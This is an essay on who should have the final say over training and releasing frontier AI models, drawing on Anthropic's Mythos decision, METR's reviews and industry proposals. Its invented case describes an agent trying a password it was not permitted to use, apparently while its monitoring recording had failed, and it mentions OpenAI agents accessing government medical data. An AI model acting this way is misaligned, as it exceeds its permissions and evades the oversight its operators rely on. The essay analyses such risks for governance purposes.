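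Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, specialists document their findings about a model's risks, colleagues comment, and the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final determination. For Mythos Preview, the officer had fewer useful test scores than before, because the model had reached the top of the scale on many of the objectively scored tests. That left performance trends, which Anthropic calls highly noisy, and reports from employees who had used the model, which it calls inherently subjective.

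In 2025, OpenAI gave good scores more weight than its testers' impressions. Anthropic had to rely on impressions because fewer and fewer of its scores were informative. Mason had faced the same shortage of data, and he made it worse by excluding the engineers from the vote. At Anthropic, the specialists at least put their views in writing before the officer decides.

The public heard about Mythos on 7 April, six weeks after Anthropic's staff began using it. The February decision to let staff use it may have been riskier than the April one, since it followed only a day of review and gave the model access to the company's own systems. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* also argues that the company missed a deadline in its own policy, but whether it did depends partly on when it deployed the model.

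Anthropic has also kept at least one later model from customers. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that the company had no plans to release an internal model that seemed more powerful than Mythos, but that it was not slowing development broadly. Withholding the model prevents customers from misusing it, but the company's researchers can still use it to build the next one.

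### Was Anthropic's research moving twice as fast?

Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for AI that compresses two years of research progress into one. In April the company judged that Mythos Preview had not crossed this threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that the company's public risk report in August described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold.

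METR saw a private version of the report in which Anthropic sounded less certain. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

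METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low. Unlike the company, the review considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The public report omitted some of the doubt the company had expressed in the private one, much as engineers' doubts dropped out of NASA's flight reviews.

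*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also gives METR's own estimate. Most of the team thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Brinsa, a rate 1.3 times or three times the old one would not have surprised them, and the benchmark scores could support anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the assumptions. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported the central figure.

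The company's private wording is better evidence that the public statement about July's models was too confident, because an estimate for October cannot prove that statement wrong. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further than her colleagues' review. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes her view that, judging by METR's report and Anthropic's policy, the company seemed to have already passed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

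METR could publish its disagreement but had no power to stop anything. Anthropic could decline METR's requests for information, and it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative because it said the evidence could help other developers go faster. METR kept control of its conclusions and could disclose where a redaction mattered. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and by then its Responsible Scaling Officer, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Readers therefore have to trust either METR or Anthropic on much of it.

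METR had worked under tighter terms before. Anthropic could veto publication of Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which assessed another part of the August report, though it made no redactions. In May, METR (2026) had reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report and expected the company to update the public version. As far as outsiders can tell, these reviews have affected Anthropic's reports more than the systems it builds. Even so, Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credited the company with revealing a lot in August that it could have kept to itself, some of it alarming.

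### Objections that outsiders never hear about

The testers' unease about GPT-4o became public only because the update failed so visibly that OpenAI had to explain what happened. Davis had interviewed engineers and managers at ordinary companies partly to learn about concerns that no public failure had exposed.

Successful objections can also go unseen by the public. GPT-6.1 Astra had a planned launch date, and the Wall Street Journal found out about the cancellation before OpenAI confirmed it. But a company could quietly delay a model that nobody outside had heard of, and its staff would get no public credit for stopping it.

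Suppose staff at each of two companies object to 20 releases. Executives at the first company overrule 15 of the objections and cancel the other 5 releases, while executives at the second overrule 5 and cancel 15. At each company, one release that went ahead over an objection goes badly wrong in public, and one cancellation reaches the newspapers. Outsiders see one win and one loss for the staff at each company, even though staff at the second prevailed three times as often.

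Companies also have some control over when bad news comes out. Jackson writes that after OpenAI's agents accessed Australian government medical data, the company seemingly did not tell officials for weeks. Even a complete list of objections would leave out people who, like Russell, disagreed but kept quiet.

To learn how often staff prevail, outsiders would need to know how many objections staff raised, how many of those the executives accepted, and what happened when the executives did not accept one. OpenAI already records its Safety Advisory Group's reasoning, and it could publish how often its leaders rejected the group's advice without revealing anything about how its models work.

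## Who should have the last word on training and release?

AI companies have mostly given the last word to their executives, but they could give it to technical staff or to a body outside the project, and governments could take it themselves.

An invented case helps test these arrangements. A company plans to release a new AI agent in a week. Five evaluators have run it on forty long tasks while a monitor recorded what it did. In two tasks, the recording failed for a few minutes, during which the agent tried a password it had no permission to use. The timing may be a coincidence, or the agent may have noticed that the recording had stopped. The evaluators can't reproduce the behavior, so they can't estimate how often it would happen with customers. Three of them want four more weeks of testing, while the other two would go ahead with the release. The company's safety policy has no threshold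 for such a result. A rival will launch a similar agent in three days.

### A veto for technical staff

Davis wrote about engineers like Lund, not AI researchers, but his reasoning suggests letting the company's safety staff stop the release. AI researchers have no profession to back them as engineers do, so a company rule giving them a formal veto would provide some of the protection that Davis expects from a code of ethics. An evaluator who stopped a dangerous release would be doing her assigned work, so she would not have to risk her job over a matter of personal conscience. An executive also could not leave the objectors out of the vote, as Mason did.

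Suppose three of five evaluators object to a release. It stops if any one of them can block it or if a majority can, but it goes ahead if all five must object. A company that promises to let its technical staff decide still has to choose among these rules. Letting any individual stop a release would probably block most releases, as it would have blocked all twelve of Hans Mark's launches, so a small panel with a voting rule makes more sense.

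Staff may also own shares that lose value if the launch is late. This is a better reason to doubt the two evaluators who would go ahead than the three who would wait, who may be arguing against their own financial interests. Paying panel members in cash would remove some of the doubt.

The complaint that safety staff are accountable to nobody outside the company is harder to answer. If they block a model that would have helped hospital patients, the patients cannot appeal. Supporters of the veto can reply that imposing a new danger on strangers requires more of a mandate than refusing to impose one. That argument justifies a four-week delay, but not a permanent ban, which would let a few employees decide what everyone else may use.

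### An executive who has to answer for it

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, thinks the danger from AI depends heavily on how companies build it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects stopping AI development, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and partly because he thinks companies can build it safely. He also thinks a leading company can pull the others toward better practices, for example through recruitment. When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he finds that those companies then take more interest in the practice.

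If he is right, a release decision involves rivals, customers and governments as well as test results, and evaluators see only part of this. That is a good argument for having one named executive hear the evaluators and then decide. In the invented case, she might know that the rival's safeguards are worse than her own company's. If her customers would buy the rival's agent instead, delaying release might protect hardly anyone. Naming one executive also makes it clear who is responsible if the decision is wrong.

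The rival's launch weakens the case for waiting but does not remove it when the possible harm is large, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the evaluators have found a real fault that would cause serious harm after release, and that four weeks of testing would catch such a fault three times out of four. Waiting then has a 3.75% chance of preventing the harm, so it is worthwhile if the harm would be more than about 27 times as bad as the delay. If half of the harm would happen anyway because customers switched to an equally faulty rival, the threshold rises to about 53 times.

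The calculation also shows why an executive may be the wrong person to do it. Suppose her company would bear only a tenth of the harm, through lawsuits and lost customers, but all of the cost of the delay. If she considers only the company's interests, she will wait only when the harm is more than about 267 times as bad as the delay, even if she ignores the rival.

This is close to what Mason asked of Lund. He wanted someone who understood the engineers' warning to weigh it along with everything else, and a company that gives the decision to its chief executive asks for the same thing every time. Jackson thinks the financial incentive to have the best model on the market is too strong for anyone to rely on a company's good intentions. Even if OpenAI behaves sensibly, he expects the companies trailing it to be tempted to rush past safety concerns to catch up. Dave Karpf, who regularly critiques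 essays by technology executives, makes a similar point about Amodei in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He accepts that Amodei's worry about AI is genuine, but notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public.

Executives can answer that they have already accepted losses for safety. Amodei writes that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or a good part of its lead, and OpenAI says its pause in September was costly too. These are the companies' own accounts, though. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts the company, and sometimes doesn't.

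A stricter procedure would be a better answer than a good record. The company could require its executive to reply to the evaluators in writing before overruling them, which Thiokol never required of Mason. She could not honestly write that the password attempts were a coincidence, because nobody knows whether they were. She would have to write that she was accepting the risk because of the rival, and a court might later read this. Amodei and Mowshowitz both want AI companies to remain liable when they cause harm by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with every AI law, but neither thinks liability alone can keep people safe.

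### A body outside the project

A committee of the company's board would not be responsible for delivering a launch. Many large companies already use this arrangement for internal audit. The auditors check how managers handle risk and report to a board committee, so that the managers cannot suppress the findings.

A safety case would give such a committee an argument it could judge without running any tests. Suppose the company argues that the agent will sometimes exceed its permissions, that the monitor will catch it when it does, and that staff will then stop it before it does any damage. The evaluators' result undermines the second claim, and the argument fails if the monitor sometimes misses things. The committee can reach that conclusion without knowing how often the agent misbehaves during a gap in the recording.

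The release would then wait until someone repaired the argument, perhaps by making the agent stop whenever the recording fails. This would have suited Boisjoly, who could not quantify the risk either but could show that Thiokol had lost one of its reasons for thinking the joint was safe.

The committee still has to notice that the step has failed. Barrett and colleagues worry that people can approve a safety case that nobody has thought through, and part-time directors with a week to decide might well do that. An executive could truthfully tell them that the recording was down for only a few minutes, which sounds reassuring.

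Outside assessors with technical training would be harder to reassure. In September 2026 Amodei proposed that every leading AI company give a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. He compared them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to bring in such evaluators from several organizations and let them see what the company's own risk teams see. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor figures such as the share of the company's research that AI carries out.

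None of this gives them the last word. In the invented case, an embedded evaluator could look at the recordings and say publicly that she was worried, if her agreement with the company allowed it, but the company would still release the agent on time.

Karpf doubts that the evaluators would be independent. Bank supervisors work inside banks because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Karpf quotes another writer's complaint that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises junior jobs at around $400,000 a year, so an evaluator who does similar work at the next desk for a fifth of the money will eventually apply for one. If she earns the same as Anthropic's staff, the money will probably come from people with a stake in the company. Karpf expects the evaluators to end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting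 firm that approved Enron's misleading accounts before Enron collapsed in 2001.

METR's record is better than this comparison suggests, since it publicly disagreed with Anthropic about how fast the company's research was speeding up. But even assessors with much better access would often have to rely on judgment. METR acknowledged that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it.

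Karpf is really objecting to evaluators whom a company invites and can send away. A law could require companies to admit evaluators. It could also fund them through a fee on the whole industry and bar them for some years from working for companies they had assessed. Amodei now wants legislation that includes embedded evaluators, so he and Karpf disagree less about such a law than about whether the industry should help write it.

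### Limits agreed among companies

All three arrangements so far leave the rival free to launch on Thursday. In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed that AI companies deal with this problem together.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, made the first version of the proposal. A week later, Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president, set out two principles in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. The first is that companies should limit how far AI may exceed human ability, though they could raise the limits as safety methods improve. The second is that a company should have to show that its safeguards are good enough before it goes past each limit.

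They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The model gives a probability p to each word (in practice, each piece of a word) that actually comes next. The average of −ln p over the whole text is called the loss, and perplexity is e raised to that average. A model that always gave the right word a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely words.

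*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the proposal leaves open where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, and what would happen if one did not. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026) goes further and calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a little unfair, because a limit that moves only when a company can show better safeguards would still stop a company that couldn't, though only after someone had set the first limit.

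Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomes the idea of shared measures and publishes Anthropic's own figures, but has three objections to basing a limit on loss.

Loss measures only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out reinforcement learning, which can make a model much more capable. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives Kaplan's examples, which use a combined capability score. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

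Kaplan next objects that companies could easily cheat by changing their training to make a model's loss look worse without making the model less capable. He also fears that a limit on the first stage would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to teach a model to act against people's intentions. Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for this kind of training and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) mentions that Anthropic also worries that companies held back by a limit could use the time to find better training methods.

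These are good objections to using loss alone, but Pachocki wanted limits based on loss "and other measurements". Kaplan suggests measuring how capable a model is when its training is complete, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. The two companies therefore seem closer to agreement than their exchange might suggest, although neither has said at what number a company should have to stop.

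For the company with the worrying agent, a limit on perplexity would probably make no difference, because both agents could be well below it. A limit based on monitoring would matter a great deal. Altman and Brockman say the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, and Kaplan would measure the same thing. Two suspicious gaps in a recording are evidence about whether people can. If both companies had accepted such a limit, the rival would have to look for the same fault in its own agent, and the executive would lose her best reason for hurrying. But she would have to trust a competitor to report a result it could easily withhold.

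### A public authority

Jackson thought OpenAI was right to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra, but he found it "incredibly worrying" that the decision belonged to OpenAI. He wants governments to assess new models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

The best argument for this is that the public bears most of the risk, and nobody can ask everyone at risk for consent. Other experts made similar arguments to the Science Media Centre that week. Fazl Barez did not want such choices to depend only on a company's voluntary process. Denis Newman-Griffis, who studies AI in health care, wanted governments, not AI companies, to write enforceable rules. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems, said that nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail.

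Brakes are an easy case, though, because engineers know how to test them and how well they should work. An official who had to license the agent in the invented case would have the same two recordings as everyone else, and would probably understand them less well.

The US government does not want the last word on training and release. On 29 September, the day after OpenAI confirmed the cancellation, the White House published an accord signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, and is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).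 Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described the terms more bluntly, saying the companies were to press ahead, sound optimistic and police themselves.

There are serious arguments against licensing. A licensing office would decide which companies may compete, so large companies would have a strong incentive to influence it. Barez himself worries about companies capturing regulation for their own benefit. Altman and Brockman think competition helps prevent power from becoming too concentrated, and an office that approved only a few developers would reduce competition. Governments also want powerful AI for their own security and might approve a dangerous model because a foreign rival had one. Officials may also wait too long to approve useful models, because they usually get more blame for approving something harmful than for delaying something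 useful.

Jackson could answer several of these points by requiring licenses only for the few models that might cause a disaster, so that small companies could ignore the requirement. The authority could hire outside assessors for technical questions and keep the decision itself, much as the FAA reviewed the most critical parts of the 737 MAX-7 and left other work to Boeing. A deadline for the authority to approve a model or explain its refusal would also help.

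A government that wants the model too much is a harder problem. Licensing cannot protect the public if the licensing authority is in as much of a hurry as the company, as some FAA managers apparently were when they bypassed their own staff to reach agreements with Boeing.

In the invented case, a licensing authority would have a large advantage over everybody else because it could require the rival to run the same test before Thursday. Neither company could then gain by ignoring the result, and with two agents to study, the evaluators might find out sooner whether the password attempts were a coincidence. The authority would lose this advantage if the rival were in another country, which is why Amodei also wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety.

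Amodei's plan for legislation, at least in outline, stops short of what Jackson wants. It calls for risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to keep AI from taking over the work of improving itself, and a slower pace for the most advanced models. He would let states pass stricter laws than the federal one. Karpf complained in September that Amodei's earlier proposals would all benefit Anthropic, and that Amodei wanted the government to require every company to do the testing and auditing that Anthropic already did. The new outline also includes testing and auditing, so the same complaint could apply to it. That is a reason to examine it carefully, but a rule that benefits a company can also make people safer.

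### Adding a veto that can only stop

A company can combine these arrangements, because the power to stop a release is separate from the power to order one. Suppose any two members of the five-person panel can stop a release for 30 days. The chief executive cannot lift the stop, though she can cancel or change the release. The board's committee can lift the stop early, but only after reading a written answer to the objection and hearing an outside assessor's opinion of that answer. For the most dangerous models, a public authority must also approve the release.

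Three evaluators object on Monday, so the release stops. The executive appeals to the committee, arguing that the rival will win the market. The committee asks what would catch the agent if the recording failed. Nobody has an answer, so the release remains stopped. The rival launches on Thursday. By then the executive has a strong reason to compromise, and she offers to let a few customers use a version that cannot open other accounts and shuts down whenever the monitor does. The panel accepts, and testing continues.

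The company loses some sales, and the agent may turn out to be harmless. But nobody had to prove it was dangerous, and no evaluator had to persuade her own boss.

Requiring more approvals also stops more harmless releases. Suppose the panel, the committee and the authority would each stop half of the dangerous releases and a tenth of the harmless ones. If they judged independently, together they would stop 87.5% of the dangerous releases and about 27% of the harmless ones. But their judgments would not be independent if all three relied on the same evaluators' report. All three would probably miss anything the evaluators missed, so three approvals would give little more protection than one. An outside assessor who runs her own tests therefore adds more safety than another committee does.

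A veto on training is harder to design because, before a run begins, there is only a forecast to object to. Once a run is under way, stopping it loses time and leaves the company paying for idle computers, but staff can save the model and resume later without losing the work already done. OpenAI's procedure for pausing suspicious runs already works this way.

Stopping can also be unsafe. If the new agent repairs a flaw in one that customers already use, a 30-day stop leaves them with the flaw. The panel's veto should therefore not apply to repairs, extra safeguards or withdrawals.

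The veto should also cover use inside the company. While the committee considers the release, the agent may be working on the company's own systems, where it could try many passwords, and a veto that covered only customers would let that work continue.
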